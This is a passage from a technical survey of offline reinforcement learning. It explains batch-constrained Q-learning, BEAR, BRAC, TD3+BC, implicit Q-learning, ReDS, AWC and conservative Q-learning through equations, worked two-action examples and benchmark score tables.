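| 1 | 0.23 | 1.23 |
| 5 | 0.12 | 1.12 |

Because the value estimates are correct here, the penalty prevents no mistakes, and any reward lost to it is due to over-conservatism. The loss also depends on how rare the good action is in the data. If the behaviour policy had taken action 2 only 1% of the time, the penalised policy would choose it with probability 0.60 instead of 0.94 at $\tau = 0.2$. The effect of $\tau$ depends on the scale of the rewards, since multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing $\tau$ by ten.

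A *support constraint* allows any action that the data contain, however rare. In practice, an action must have some minimum probability in the data to be allowed. With a minimum of 0.05, the agent can always take action 2 and earn 2, but with a minimum of 0.2, it can only take action 1 and earns less than plain imitation.

### Batch-constrained Q-learning

For an agent that keeps its values in a table, batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) changes only the maximum in the training target:

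$$\text{target} = r + \gamma \max_{a'\,:\,(s',a')\in\mathcal{D}} Q(s',a')$$

The agent maximises only over actions that the dataset $\mathcal{D}$ contains for the next state. For the commuter, this excludes Mill Lane, and High Street's target returns to −15. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that in a deterministic environment this method converges to the best policy that uses only recorded state-action pairs, as long as every recorded next state also has a recorded action or ends the episode. From any recorded state, that policy is at least as good as the behaviour policy.

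With continuous actions, the agent can't look up which ones the data contain, so BCQ approximates the rule:

1. A generative model, trained to produce actions like the recorded ones in a given state, proposes $n$ candidates.
2. A small perturbation network shifts each candidate by at most $\Phi$, towards actions that the critic scores higher.
3. The agent takes the candidate with the highest Q-value.

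The strength of the constraint depends on $n$ and $\Phi$. BCQ is close to behavioural cloning when $n = 1$ and $\Phi = 0$, and it approaches ordinary Q-learning with unlimited candidates and a $\Phi$ as wide as the action range. In the two-action problem, with a perfect generative model and no perturbation, the agent takes action 2 whenever at least one candidate is action 2. This happens with probability $1 - 0.9^n$, which is 0.65 with ten candidates and 0.995 with fifty.

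BCQ is pessimistic in a second way. It trains two critics and sets the target to a weighted average of their estimates, with more weight on the lower one. This penalises states where the critics disagree.

In the 2018 experiments, BCQ matched or beat the behaviour policy in all three settings where plain DDPG had failed. It also did so in a fourth, with 100,000 transitions from an expert that acted at random 30% of the time and had noise added to its other actions. Behavioural cloning outperformed BCQ only when the data came from an expert with no added randomness in its actions.

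### BEAR and the case for matching support

In *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019) argue that BCQ is too strict because it implicitly keeps the whole distribution of actions close to the data. If the behaviour policy chose actions almost uniformly at random, the dataset would cover every action, which is ideal for learning values, but a policy that had to resemble the behaviour policy would also act almost at random. Extrapolation error comes from actions outside the data, so a constraint only needs to exclude those actions and can leave the probabilities of the others free.

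Their analysis puts the trade-off in one bound. Let $\Pi$ be the set of policies that the agent may use in its backups. In the long run, the agent's expected loss is at most

$$\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,C(\Pi)\,\bar\delta \;+\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,L(\Pi)$$

$C(\Pi)$ measures how far policies in $\Pi$ can stray from the data, $\bar\delta$ is an average of the errors in the backups, and $L(\Pi)$ is the loss in a single backup from leaving better policies out of $\Pi$. Enlarging $\Pi$ raises $C$ and lowers $L$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the first factor is 9,900 and the second is 100, so small value errors can outweigh a fairly large $L$. Kumar and colleagues show that $C$ stays bounded if $\Pi$ contains every policy that avoids actions below a minimum probability in the data. This justifies a support constraint, although the bound can still be very loose if the policies reach states that the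 data rarely contain.

Their algorithm, BEAR (bootstrapping error accumulation reduction), needs a way to enforce this from samples. It uses the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), which compares two sets of actions through a kernel $k$, a function that scores how similar two actions are. For actions $x$ from one policy and $y$ from another,

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \text{mean}\;k(x,x') - 2\,\text{mean}\;k(x,y) + \text{mean}\;k(y,y')$$

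The result is small when actions from different sets are about as similar as actions from the same set. The actor then solves

$$\max_\pi \;\mathbb{E}\left[\min_j Q_j(s,a)\right] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_s\left[\text{MMD}(\mathcal{D}(s),\pi(\cdot|s))\right] \le \varepsilon$$

where the minimum runs over several critics. The limit $\varepsilon$ sets the strength, and Kumar and colleagues use 0.05. MMD is really a measure of distance between distributions. They argue from simulations that with only a few samples it hardly distinguishes a distribution from a uniform one over the same support, so it works as a rough support constraint. Four or five samples per state worked slightly better than ten.

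In 2019 tests by Kumar and colleagues, BEAR clearly outperformed BCQ and plain TD3 (a later version of DDPG) on a million transitions from a half-trained policy. BCQ's results there were often close to those of behaviour cloning. On random data, BCQ did poorly and TD3, which has no constraint, often did well. This fits the argument, since random behaviour leaves few actions outside the data. When they replaced MMD with KL divergence, returns on the medium-quality data fell, even after they tuned the KL version by hand.

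### BRAC finds little difference between the measures

Wu, Tucker and Nachum (2019), in *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning*, built a common framework, BRAC (behaviour regularised actor-critic), to find out which of these design choices matter. BRAC subtracts a divergence $D$ between the learned policy and the behaviour policy, with weight $\alpha$. The actor maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[Q(s,a)\right] - \alpha\,D\big(\pi(\cdot|s),\pi_b(\cdot|s)\big)$$

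and the critic's target is

$$r + \gamma\Big(Q(s',a') - \alpha\,D\big(\pi(\cdot|s'),\pi_b(\cdot|s')\big)\Big)$$

With KL divergence, the actor's objective is the same as in the two-action problem, with $\alpha$ in place of $\tau$. Wu and colleagues call the full scheme a *value penalty*, and call it *policy regularisation* if the critic's target leaves out the divergence. The value penalty also lowers the value of actions that lead to states where the policy will later depart from the data.

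The experiments used five datasets of a million transitions for each of four simulated robots, collected by half-trained policies with various kinds of noise. After each variant was tuned over six learning rates and five constraint strengths, most of the differences were small. The value penalty did slightly better than policy regularisation but was slightly more sensitive to its settings. KL, MMD and the Wasserstein distance gave similar results, and measures designed to match support brought no clear benefit.

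This conflicts with the KL comparison in the BEAR paper. Wu and colleagues report that KL looks worse than it is when run with settings tuned for MMD. They also found that the policy almost never met BEAR's limit $\varepsilon$, so the penalty weight, which BEAR adjusts automatically to meet that limit, kept rising during training. BEAR was in effect running with a large penalty rather than a support constraint, and a fixed weight did modestly better. BEAR's success in 2019 is therefore weak evidence for matching support, although the argument for matching support may still be right.

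Wu and colleagues chose their settings using test runs in the simulator. They also tried choosing them by the critic's Q-values, as an offline learner might, but found that these were a poor guide to actual performance. *BRAC+* (2021) proves, under mild assumptions, that Q-values can diverge even when the policy update includes a behaviour penalty, and adds a penalty on the critic's gradient to prevent this.

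### TD3+BC adds one imitation term

If the choice of divergence matters so little, the simplest one may do. Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add behavioural cloning to the actor's objective in TD3:

$$\max_\pi\;\Big(\lambda\;\text{mean}\;Q(s,\pi(s)) \;-\; \text{mean}\;\lVert a-\pi(s)\rVert^2\Big)$$

Both means are over the recorded state-action pairs, and the squared term penalises the distance between the policy's action and the recorded one. Since $\lambda$ multiplies the Q-value, a larger $\lambda$ weakens the constraint. The only other change is rescaling the features of each state to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In 2021, the method matched the best methods of the time on D4RL in less than half their running time.

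To keep the two terms in proportion, TD3+BC divides the Q-values by their average size in each training batch, as *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) describes. Multiplying every reward by ten then leaves the balance unchanged, unlike in the KL example, but adding a constant to every reward does change it. If the values of two actions rise from 1 and 2 to 101 and 102, the difference between them stays the same but becomes tiny after the division, and the imitation term dominates.

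The right weight on the normalised Q-value, where 0 gives plain behaviour cloning, also varies between tasks. *Towards Human-Level Bimanual Dexterous Manipulation with Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the official weight as 2.5 but uses 0.2 for its own tasks with two robot hands because smaller weights performed better.

The simplicity of TD3+BC also helped Fujimoto and Gu separate the effects of algorithms from those of implementation details. When they removed the minor implementation changes from two more complex methods, including conservative Q-learning, performance dropped sharply on many tasks. They also found that policies trained offline, including with TD3+BC, varied greatly in performance between episodes and between late stages of training. Average scores don't show this variation.

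### Implicit Q-learning never asks about unseen actions

The methods so far all compute Q-values for actions that the learned policy proposes, and then try to keep those actions familiar. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine avoid the step altogether in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (2021). Their method (IQL) trains a separate network $V(s)$ to estimate the value of the better recorded actions in a state, and puts it in the critic's target:

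$$\text{target} = r + \gamma V(s')$$

To fit $V$, it uses *expectile regression*, which weights errors differently according to their sign. With $u = Q(s,a) - V(s)$ for a recorded action $a$, the loss is

$$\left|\eta - \mathbb{1}\{u<0\}\right|\,u^2$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}\{u<0\}$ is 1 if $u$ is negative and 0 otherwise. The expectile $\eta$ (usually written $\tau$) lies between 0.5 and 1. A recorded action worth more than $V$ pulls it up with weight $\eta$, and one worth less pulls it down with weight $1-\eta$. In the two-action problem, the pulls balance when

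$$0.1\,\eta\,(2-V) = 0.9\,(1-\eta)\,(V-1)$$

This gives $V = 1.10$ at $\eta = 0.5$, the average value of the recorded actions. $V$ rises to 1.21 at $\eta = 0.7$, 1.50 at 0.9 and 1.92 at 0.99, approaching the value of the best recorded action.

A low expectile is therefore a form of pessimism. At $\eta = 0.7$, an earlier state that leads to this decision receives a value of 1.21, although the agent could get 2. Rawat describes 0.7 as a balance between exploiting the best recorded actions and limiting the effect of noise. If the Q-values contain errors, a very high expectile favours actions the critic overrates. This brings back the upward bias of the maximum, though only among recorded actions.

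The policy comes from weighted behavioural cloning. Each recorded action counts in proportion to

$$e^{\beta\,(Q(s,a)-V(s))}$$

With enough data and a flexible policy, the result is proportional to $\pi_b(a)\,e^{\beta Q(a)}$, which is the KL solution with $\tau = 1/\beta$. IQL therefore has two settings that affect caution. The expectile controls how good the agent expects its later decisions to be, and $\beta$ controls how far the policy moves from the recorded frequencies. With $\beta = 1$, the policy takes action 2 only 23% of the time, even with a perfect critic. *Test-time Offline Reinforcement Learning on Goal-related Experience* (2025) mentions the alternative of keeping IQL's critic and training the policy with a TD3+BC-style loss.

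### One penalty weight for every state

The two-action problem has an easy remedy, which is to lower $\tau$. That remedy fails when different states need different amounts of caution. Suppose the data contain two kinds of state. In a room, the probabilities and values are those of the two-action problem. In a hallway, the behaviour policy goes straight 99% of the time, with a value of 1, and the critic wrongly gives the remaining action, which hits a wall, a value of 3. The KL solution with one $\tau$ for both states is:

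| $\tau$ | Room: probability of the better action | Hallway: probability of hitting the wall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.94 | over 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 0.12 | 0.01 |

No row is good in both columns, but a support constraint with a minimum probability of 0.05 works for both because it permits the better action in the room and excludes the wall.

Singh, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL With Realistic Datasets*, call such data *heteroskedastic*, meaning that the recorded behaviour varies much more in some states than in others. Nearly all drivers stop at a red light, for instance, but they merge onto a motorway in many different ways, some of them bad. Singh and colleagues measure how unevenly a policy departs from the data by

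$$C_{\text{diff}} = \mathbb{E}_{s_1,s_2}\left[\left(\sqrt{\frac{D(s_1)}{\mu(s_1)}} - \sqrt{\frac{D(s_2)}{\mu(s_2)}}\right)^{2}\right]$$

where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are two states that the policy visits, $D(s)$ is its divergence from the behaviour policy in state $s$, and $\mu(s)$ is that state's share of the data. When $C_{\text{diff}}$ is large, a penalty on the distribution needs a large weight to guarantee that the policy is not much worse than the behaviour policy. But their upper limit on the improvement falls as the weight rises. This holds even for the best possible weight, so better tuning doesn't remove the problem.

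They tested this first in a grid maze of 24 by 16 cells, with narrow hallways joining wide rooms. In the hallways, the actions in the data always lead towards the goal, while in the rooms they are a mix of random moves and moves away from it. Conservative Q-learning, which implicitly imposes a distribution constraint, failed to reach the goal at every penalty weight they tried. Advantage-weighted regression, an older method with the same kind of policy step as IQL, also failed. Strong constraints left the agent wandering in the rooms, and weak ones let it run into the hallway walls.

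ReDS (reweighting distribution constraints to support) modifies conservative Q-learning, which lowers the values of actions that the learned policy favours and raises the values of recorded actions, good or bad. ReDS trains an extra network to find recorded actions that are common but poor, and lowers their values too. The policy can then concentrate on the good recorded actions, while actions outside the data are still penalised. ReDS reached the goal in 80% of attempts.

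Singh and colleagues also made four new datasets for the AntMaze robot, in a medium and a large maze. In the "noisy" sets the amount of randomness varies across the maze, and in the "biased" sets the preferred directions do. The table gives scores from 2022, averaged over three seeds:

| Dataset | BEAR | IQL | Conservative Q-learning | ReDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| medium, noisy | 0 | 44 | 55 | 73 |
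| medium, biased | 0 | 48 | 73 | 74 |
| large, noisy | 0 | 39 | 42 | 53 |
| large, biased | 0 | 41 | 50 | 45 |

ReDS gained most on the noisy sets, where the divergence between policy and data also varied most from state to state (a standard deviation of 18, against 9 on the biased sets). With a simulated robot arm that works from camera images, ReDS raised the success rate from 6.5% to 15.1% at picking and placing an object, and from 6.1% to 23.1% on a difficult sorting task. On an easier version of the sorting task with more uniform data, it made almost no difference (31.2% and 31.4%). It also did better overall on ten Atari games with data from two or five policies.

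These results fit the theory well, but Singh and colleagues designed most of the datasets to show the effect, and chose the best stage of training for each method by testing in the environment. BEAR, the original support-matching method, also scored zero on data where matching support should have helped. The evidence is stronger for varying the strength of the constraint by state, as ReDS does, than for every method whose theory uses a support constraint.

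The same work helps explain why BRAC found no benefit from matching support. On D4RL's own AntMaze datasets, the standard deviation of the divergence is only 2. Singh and colleagues argue that the usual benchmarks come from policies that are about equally random everywhere and centred on good actions, so a single weight suits all states. In 2019, Wu and colleagues had similarly suggested that noise in their data varied the states more than the actions within one state.

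### When the recorded policies disagree

Averaging causes a different problem when a dataset mixes several behaviour policies. Suppose a car approaches an obstacle, and half the recorded drivers steer fully left (−1) and half fully right (+1). The imitation term in TD3+BC averages $(\pi(s)-a)^2$ over the data, which is smallest when $\pi(s)$ is the average action, in this case 0, or straight ahead. The term therefore pulls the policy towards driving straight at the obstacle, which no recorded driver did.

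Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Constraint Conflict in Offline RL*, call this *constraint conflict*. Their method, Adaptive Weighted Constraint (AWC), weights each recorded action in a state by its closeness to the current policy's action:

$$w(s,a) = \frac{1}{\lVert \pi(s)-a\rVert^2 + \epsilon_w}$$

It rescales the weights in each state to add up to 1 and discards actions below a threshold. The target is then the weighted *geometric median* of the remaining actions, the point with the smallest weighted sum of distances to them. Because these distances are not squared, an outlying action pulls the median less than it would pull an average. A separate constraint network learns this target, and the actor uses the TD3+BC loss with the network's output in place of the recorded action. The weight $\lambda$ on the Q-value again sets the strength of the constraint.

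In the obstacle example, suppose the policy currently steers at 0.6 and the data contain one driver of each kind. The weights are about 0.06 for left and 0.94 for right. With a threshold of 0.1, left drops out and the target becomes steering fully right. The weights don't depend on the reward, so if left were the better side, the critic would have to move the policy left against the constraint.

The method also assumes that a state has several recorded actions to compare. In robot data, almost every state occurs only once, so its single action always has a rescaled weight of 1. The three-page paper doesn't explain how the method groups similar states. Without grouping, the method would differ from TD3+BC mainly in having a target closer to a median than to a mean.

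### Recent scores

Chen and colleagues tested AWC on nine D4RL datasets with ten seeds, and it scored best on five. It averaged 90.3, against 75.3 for TD3+BC. But PRDC, an earlier method that pulls the policy towards nearby recorded actions, averaged 90.1. AWC's advantage over PRDC is therefore mainly computational, since Chen and colleagues criticise methods like PRDC for searching the whole dataset during training.

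The comparison of Singh and colleagues from 2022 covers six of the same nine datasets, the medium-replay and medium-expert sets for the three robots. The averages over those six are:

| Method | Average score | Scores from |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 49.3 | Singh and colleagues, 2022 |
| Cloning the best 10% of episodes | 82.0 | Singh and colleagues, 2022 |
| TD3+BC | 81.0 | Singh and colleagues, 2022 |
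| IQL | 83.4 | Singh and colleagues, 2022 |
| PRDC | 93.7 | Chen and colleagues, 2026 |
| AWC | 95.7 | Chen and colleagues, 2026 |

In 2022, TD3+BC and IQL did about as well as an agent that copied only the best 10% of episodes. Much of their advantage over plain cloning on these datasets may therefore come from ignoring bad episodes, which is much easier than stitching together parts of different ones. The later methods do better, but part of that gap could come from tuning. Five of the six TD3+BC scores in the 2026 comparison match the 2022 scores exactly, so Chen and colleagues probably took them from earlier work instead of tuning the method again.

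Tuning and network design can change these comparisons considerably. Tarasov and colleagues started from this observation in *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which introduced ReBRAC. ReBRAC keeps the squared imitation penalty in TD3+BC's actor loss and adds one to the critic's target, with a separate weight for each. It also adopts choices that had become common in newer methods, such as deeper networks, larger training batches and layer normalisation in the critic, which keeps its internal signals at a stable scale.

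Flow Q-learning, from Park, Li and Levine (2025), keeps a similar penalty but improves the model of the data. It first clones the dataset with a flow-matching model. This model turns random noise into an action through a series of small steps and can represent separate clusters of actions, such as "left" and "right". A second network learns to produce an action from the same noise in a single step. Its loss rewards a high Q-value and penalises the squared distance from the flow model's action, with a user-set weight. Because the two actions come from the same noise, the penalty pulls the second network towards a left swerve for some noise and a right swerve for other noise, rather than towards their average. The 2026 comparison includes neither ReBRAC nor flow Q-learning, so AWC's lead there is over older or less thoroughly tuned methods.

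## Conservative Q-learning: lowering the value of unrecorded actions

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) changes the critic itself, whereas behaviour constraints leave the critic's mistakes in place and keep the policy away from them. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) adds a term to the critic's training loss that lowers the Q-values of actions the policy tends to choose and raises those of recorded actions. CQL needs no separate policy constraint and no fitted model of the behaviour policy. Adding the term to a standard agent such as soft actor-critic takes about 20 lines of code.

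### The plain penalty

An ordinary critic fits each Q-value to its bootstrapped target, written $y(s,a)$ here, by minimising the squared error over the dataset. The simplest version of CQL (Equation 1 in the paper) adds the average Q-value of actions drawn from some distribution $\mu(a|s)$, with weight $\alpha$:

$$\min_Q\;\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D},\,a\sim\mu}\left[Q(s,a)\right] \;+\; \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\big(Q(s,a)-y(s,a)\big)^2\right]$$

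The states come from the dataset and only the actions come from $\mu$. The first term pulls Q-values down, and the second resists in proportion to how often the dataset contains the action. For an agent that keeps its values in a table, setting the derivative to zero gives

$$Q(s,a) = y(s,a) - \alpha\,\frac{\mu(a|s)}{\hat\pi_b(a|s)}$$

where $\hat\pi_b(a|s)$ is the action's share of the records for that state.

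In the earlier two-action problem, the data contain action 1 (worth 1) 90% of the time and action 2 (worth 2) 10% of the time. There is no later decision, so the targets are the true values. If $\mu$ picks each action half the time, the critic learns $1 - 0.56\alpha$ for action 1 and $2 - 5\alpha$ for action 2. The rarer action loses nine times as much, and once $\alpha$ exceeds 0.225, its learned value falls below that of action 1.

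Theorem 3.1 turns the formula into a guarantee. With high probability, for every recorded state and every action,

$$\hat Q(s,a) \;\le\; Q^\pi(s,a) - \alpha\left[(I-\gamma P^\pi)^{-1}\frac{\mu}{\hat\pi_b}\right]\!(s,a) + \left[(I-\gamma P^\pi)^{-1}\frac{C R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)\sqrt{|\mathcal{D}|}}\right]\!(s,a)$$

The operator $(I-\gamma P^\pi)^{-1}$ computes the discounted sum of a quantity over the current and all later steps under policy $\pi$. The middle term is therefore the accumulated penalty, and the last term is the accumulated sampling error. Here $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, $C$ depends on how noisy the environment is, and $|\mathcal{D}|$ is the number of records of each state-action pair. If $\alpha$ is large enough for the penalty to outweigh the error, every Q-value is at or below its true value. With exact backups, any positive $\alpha$ is enough.

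The theorem assumes that values are stored in a table, that averages of the recorded rewards and transitions converge at the usual $1/\sqrt{n}$ rate, and that every action is recorded at least once in every recorded state. The last assumption excludes unrecorded actions, the case that motivated the method. These actions have no squared-error term, so in a table the penalty would drive their values to minus infinity. A neural network ties Mill Lane's value to the values of similar roads that were recorded, which limits the fall, but the theorem doesn't describe by how much.

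The required $\alpha$ can also be very large. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $C = R_{\max} = 1$, $\mu = \hat\pi_b$ and 100 records of each pair, the required $\alpha$ is 10 and the accumulated penalty is 1,000, in a problem where no return exceeds 100. A million records of each pair would reduce $\alpha$ to 0.1 and the accumulated penalty to 10. Kumar and colleagues point out that the necessary $\alpha$ shrinks as data accumulate, but the practitioner still has to choose a value for a dataset of a given size.

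### Raising the values of recorded actions

Equation 1 lowers values even when there is nothing to correct. If the policy is the behaviour policy itself and $\mu = \pi$, the ratio $\mu/\hat\pi_b$ is 1 everywhere. The critic then subtracts $\alpha$ at every step, which adds up to $\alpha/(1-\gamma)$, or 500 for $\alpha = 5$ and $\gamma = 0.99$. Equation 2 removes this by also raising the average value of the recorded actions:

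$$\min_Q\;\; \alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D},\,a\sim\mu}\left[Q(s,a)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[Q(s,a)\right]\Big) + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\big(Q(s,a)-y(s,a)\big)^2\right]$$

In a table, the result is

$$Q(s,a) = y(s,a) - \alpha\left(\frac{\mu(a|s)}{\hat\pi_b(a|s)} - 1\right)$$

An action that $\mu$ picks less often than the dataset contains it now gains value. Suppose the policy always takes action 2, $\mu = \pi$, and $\alpha = 0.05$. Action 2 gets the value $2 - 0.05 \times 9 = 1.55$, and action 1 gets 1.05, which is slightly too high. There is no longer a lower bound on each action's value, a limit that Rawat also notes. Theorem 3.2 gives a bound on the policy's average value instead. With $\mu = \pi$, and leaving out the sampling error,

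$$\hat V^\pi(s) \;\le\; V^\pi(s) - \alpha\left[(I-\gamma P^\pi)^{-1} D\right]\!(s), \qquad D(s) = \sum_a \frac{\big(\pi(a|s)-\hat\pi_b(a|s)\big)^2}{\hat\pi_b(a|s)}$$

$D$ is the chi-squared divergence, which is zero when the policy matches the data and positive otherwise. The theorem makes the same assumptions as Theorem 3.1, but with counts of states instead of state-action pairs. When sampling error is included, the required $\alpha$ grows without limit as the policy approaches the behaviour policy, because the penalty shrinks to zero while the sampling error remains.

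Kumar and colleagues prove that the dataset's own action distribution is the only choice for the raised term under which the bound holds for every policy. They extend the result to value functions that are linear in known features. For neural networks, they analyze a single small training step under a standard simplification and leave a full analysis to later work.

### The form used in practice

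Theorem 3.2 needs $\mu$ to equal the policy, but the policy changes throughout training. Instead of evaluating each version to the end, CQL picks the $\mu$ that makes the penalty largest, with a bonus for the entropy (spread) of $\mu$. The solution is $\mu(a|s) \propto e^{Q(s,a)}$, and substituting it gives Equation 4:

$$\min_Q\;\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)} - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\hat\pi_b}\left[Q(s,a)\right]\right] + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\big(Q(s,a)-y(s,a)\big)^2\right]$$

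The log-sum-exp is a smooth version of the maximum, so most of the downward push falls on the action with the highest estimated value. In the commuter's case, Mill Lane has a guessed value of −4 and the main road a value of −10. The weights $e^{-4}$ and $e^{-10}$ put more than 99% of the push on Mill Lane, while the second term raises the main road's value. If Mill Lane's value falls below the main road's, most of the push shifts to the main road.

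Since $\mu$ now follows the critic and the actual policy lags behind it, the lower bound in Theorem 3.3 also requires the policy to stay close to the one that the current Q-values imply. Kumar and colleagues therefore train the actor with a learning rate of 0.00003, a tenth of the critic's. A rate of 0.0001 worked better on some tasks but badly on those with human demonstrations.

When there are only a few discrete actions, CQL computes the sum exactly. For a robot's continuous actions, it estimates the sum by drawing ten actions uniformly at random and ten from the current policy, and weighting each by the inverse of its probability density. These weights become very noisy when the robot has many joints. On the Adroit tasks, which use a simulated hand with 24 degrees of freedom, a variant that avoids the weights trained more stably.

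Sampling is also one reason CQL can lower values that need no correction. As training continues, many of the policy's ten sampled actions fall close to recorded ones. A network cannot easily lower the value of steering at 0.50 without also lowering it at 0.51, where a driver did steer. The term that raises values counteracts this only at the recorded actions themselves, and the two effects cancel only if the sampled actions are distributed like the recorded ones. Even without a network, CQL lowers the value of a well-recorded action, such as action 2, if it is less frequent in the data than under $\mu$. *Strategically Conservative Q-Learning* (2024) attributes CQL's overly conservative policies to such excessive penalties both inside and outside the dataset.

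### A wider gap between recorded and unrecorded actions

An actor needs only the differences between Q-values, so a critic can be far too low everywhere and do no harm. Theorem 3.4 shows that, for a large enough $\alpha$, the average Q-value under the behaviour policy exceeds the average under $\mu$ by more in CQL's critic than in the true Q-function, in every state.

In a single update, the average penalty on actions drawn from the data is

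$$\alpha\sum_a \hat\pi_b(a|s)\left(\frac{\mu(a|s)}{\hat\pi_b(a|s)} - 1\right) = \alpha\,(1-1) = 0$$

so the recorded actions keep their average value. Actions drawn from $\mu$ lose $\alpha$ times the chi-squared divergence between $\mu$ and the data. The "large enough" $\alpha$ is one that also outweighs any errors left over from earlier backups.

CQL widens the gap between the values of recorded and unrecorded actions. This protects against extrapolation error, since an overrated action has to overcome the extra gap before the actor moves to it. Kumar and colleagues checked this on two Hopper datasets by comparing the values of recorded actions with the highest value among several random actions. Under BEAR, the support-matching method, the random actions had the higher values, and their lead grew during training. On expert data, BEAR's policy eventually got worse, an effect Levine and colleagues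 call "unlearning", in which returns rise at first and then collapse as training continues, even with larger datasets. Under CQL, the recorded actions generally kept the higher values, and the policy didn't collapse.

The gap widens whether or not the action recorded less often is actually worse. *Exclusively Penalized Q-learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that, as a result, the policy increasingly tends towards the recorded actions as $\alpha$ rises.

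### An implicit behaviour constraint

Theorem 3.5 states how strong that tendency is. Let $J(\pi,\hat M)$ be the return of a policy in the *empirical* environment, the one that reproduces the dataset's outcomes at their recorded frequencies. If the critic has converged under Equation 2 with $\mu = \pi$, the policy with the highest penalised value is the one that maximises

$$J(\pi,\hat M) \;-\; \frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^\pi}\left[D(s)\right]$$

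where $d^\pi$ is the share of time that the policy spends in each state of the empirical environment. CQL is thus a behaviour constraint after all, with the chi-squared divergence in place of the KL divergence or MMD. The result holds for a table of values and, again, assumes that the data contain every action in every recorded state.

Returns are sums over steps, so $\alpha$ has units of reward per step. A policy that always takes an action with a recorded share of $q$ incurs a penalty of $\alpha(1/q - 1)$ each time, which is $9\alpha$ for a share of 10% and $99\alpha$ for a share of 1%. A KL penalty would be $\tau\log(1/q)$, or $2.3\tau$ and $4.6\tau$ for the same shares, so CQL penalizes rare actions much more heavily.

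In the two-action problem, with a discount factor of 0, let $p$ be the probability of action 2. The divergence is $(p-0.1)^2/0.09$, and the policy maximises

$$1 + p - \alpha\,\frac{(p-0.1)^2}{0.09}$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $p = 0.1 + 0.045/\alpha$, capped at 1.

| $\alpha$ | Probability of action 2 | Expected reward | Value predicted by the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.000 | 2.000 | 1.550 |
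| 0.2 | 0.325 | 1.325 | 1.213 |
| 1 | 0.145 | 1.145 | 1.123 |
| 5 | 0.109 | 1.109 | 1.105 |

At $\alpha = 5$, the agent almost exactly copies the behavior in the dataset and earns 1.109, compared with 1.1 for pure imitation. It gives up the better action even though the dataset determines that action's value exactly. More data of the same kind would not help, because the penalty depends on each action's share of the records, not on the total number of records. If action 2 made up only 1% of the records, its probability at $\alpha = 0.05$ would drop from 1 to 0.109.

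These are the probabilities of the policy that is best under the penalised objective. The log-sum-exp form can even reverse the ranking of the two actions. For the same problem with $\alpha = 1$, it gives action 1 a value of 1.20 and action 2 a value of 0.23. An agent that always takes the highest-valued action then chooses action 1 and earns 1, when action 2 would earn 2. The reversal again begins at $\alpha = 0.225$.

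Levine and colleagues had warned in the same year that keeping a policy close to the behaviour policy can reduce performance considerably, since every policy close to a bad one may be far worse than the best policy the data could support. Kumar and colleagues' guarantee for the learned policy, Theorem 3.6, also uses the behaviour policy as its reference. It guarantees a return at least as high as the behaviour policy's, minus an allowance that grows with the sampling error. The bounds for pessimistic value iteration were stronger in this respect because their reference was the best policy that the data cover.

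Kumar and colleagues sketch a version that divides the penalty on each state-action pair by the number of times the pair occurs in the data, so the penalty would shrink for frequently recorded actions like action 2. Their experiments use the version without counts.

### Choosing alpha

As with the KL penalty, the right weight $\alpha$ depends on the scale of the rewards, so no single value suits all tasks. For five Atari games, Kumar and colleagues set $\alpha$ by hand to 4 when training on 1% of an online agent's recorded play, 1 when training on 10%, and 0.5 when training on the first 20%. They used larger penalties for smaller datasets, in line with the theory.

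For the robot tasks, they also tried letting training adjust $\alpha$. The user picks a budget $\tau$ for the difference between the log-sum-exp and the average value of the recorded actions, and $\alpha$ becomes a Lagrange multiplier:

$$\min_Q\,\max_{\alpha\ge 0}\;\; \alpha\left(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)} - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\hat\pi_b}\left[Q(s,a)\right]\right] - \tau\right) + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\big(Q(s,a)-y(s,a)\big)^2\right]$$

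While the difference is above $\tau$, $\alpha$ rises and the penalty gets stronger. Once the difference is below $\tau$, $\alpha$ falls towards 0.

This replaces one setting, $\alpha$, with another, $\tau$, and the results are also sensitive to $\tau$. With $\tau = 2$, $\alpha$ sometimes rose into the millions, and Q-values fell as low as minus a million. With $\tau = 10$, Q-values diverged above a million on some datasets of human demonstrations, although $\tau = 5$ gave lower bounds on the same kind of data. Kumar and colleagues settled on 10 for the locomotion robots and 5 for the Adroit hand and a simulated kitchen.

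If the budget $\tau$ is too small to meet, $\alpha$ grows for as long as training lasts. In the two-action problem, the difference cannot fall below 0.325, the entropy of the behaviour policy, whatever values the critic assigns. With any smaller $\tau$, $\alpha$ would keep growing and the policy would end up copying the data. Something similar may have happened with the robots at $\tau = 2$.

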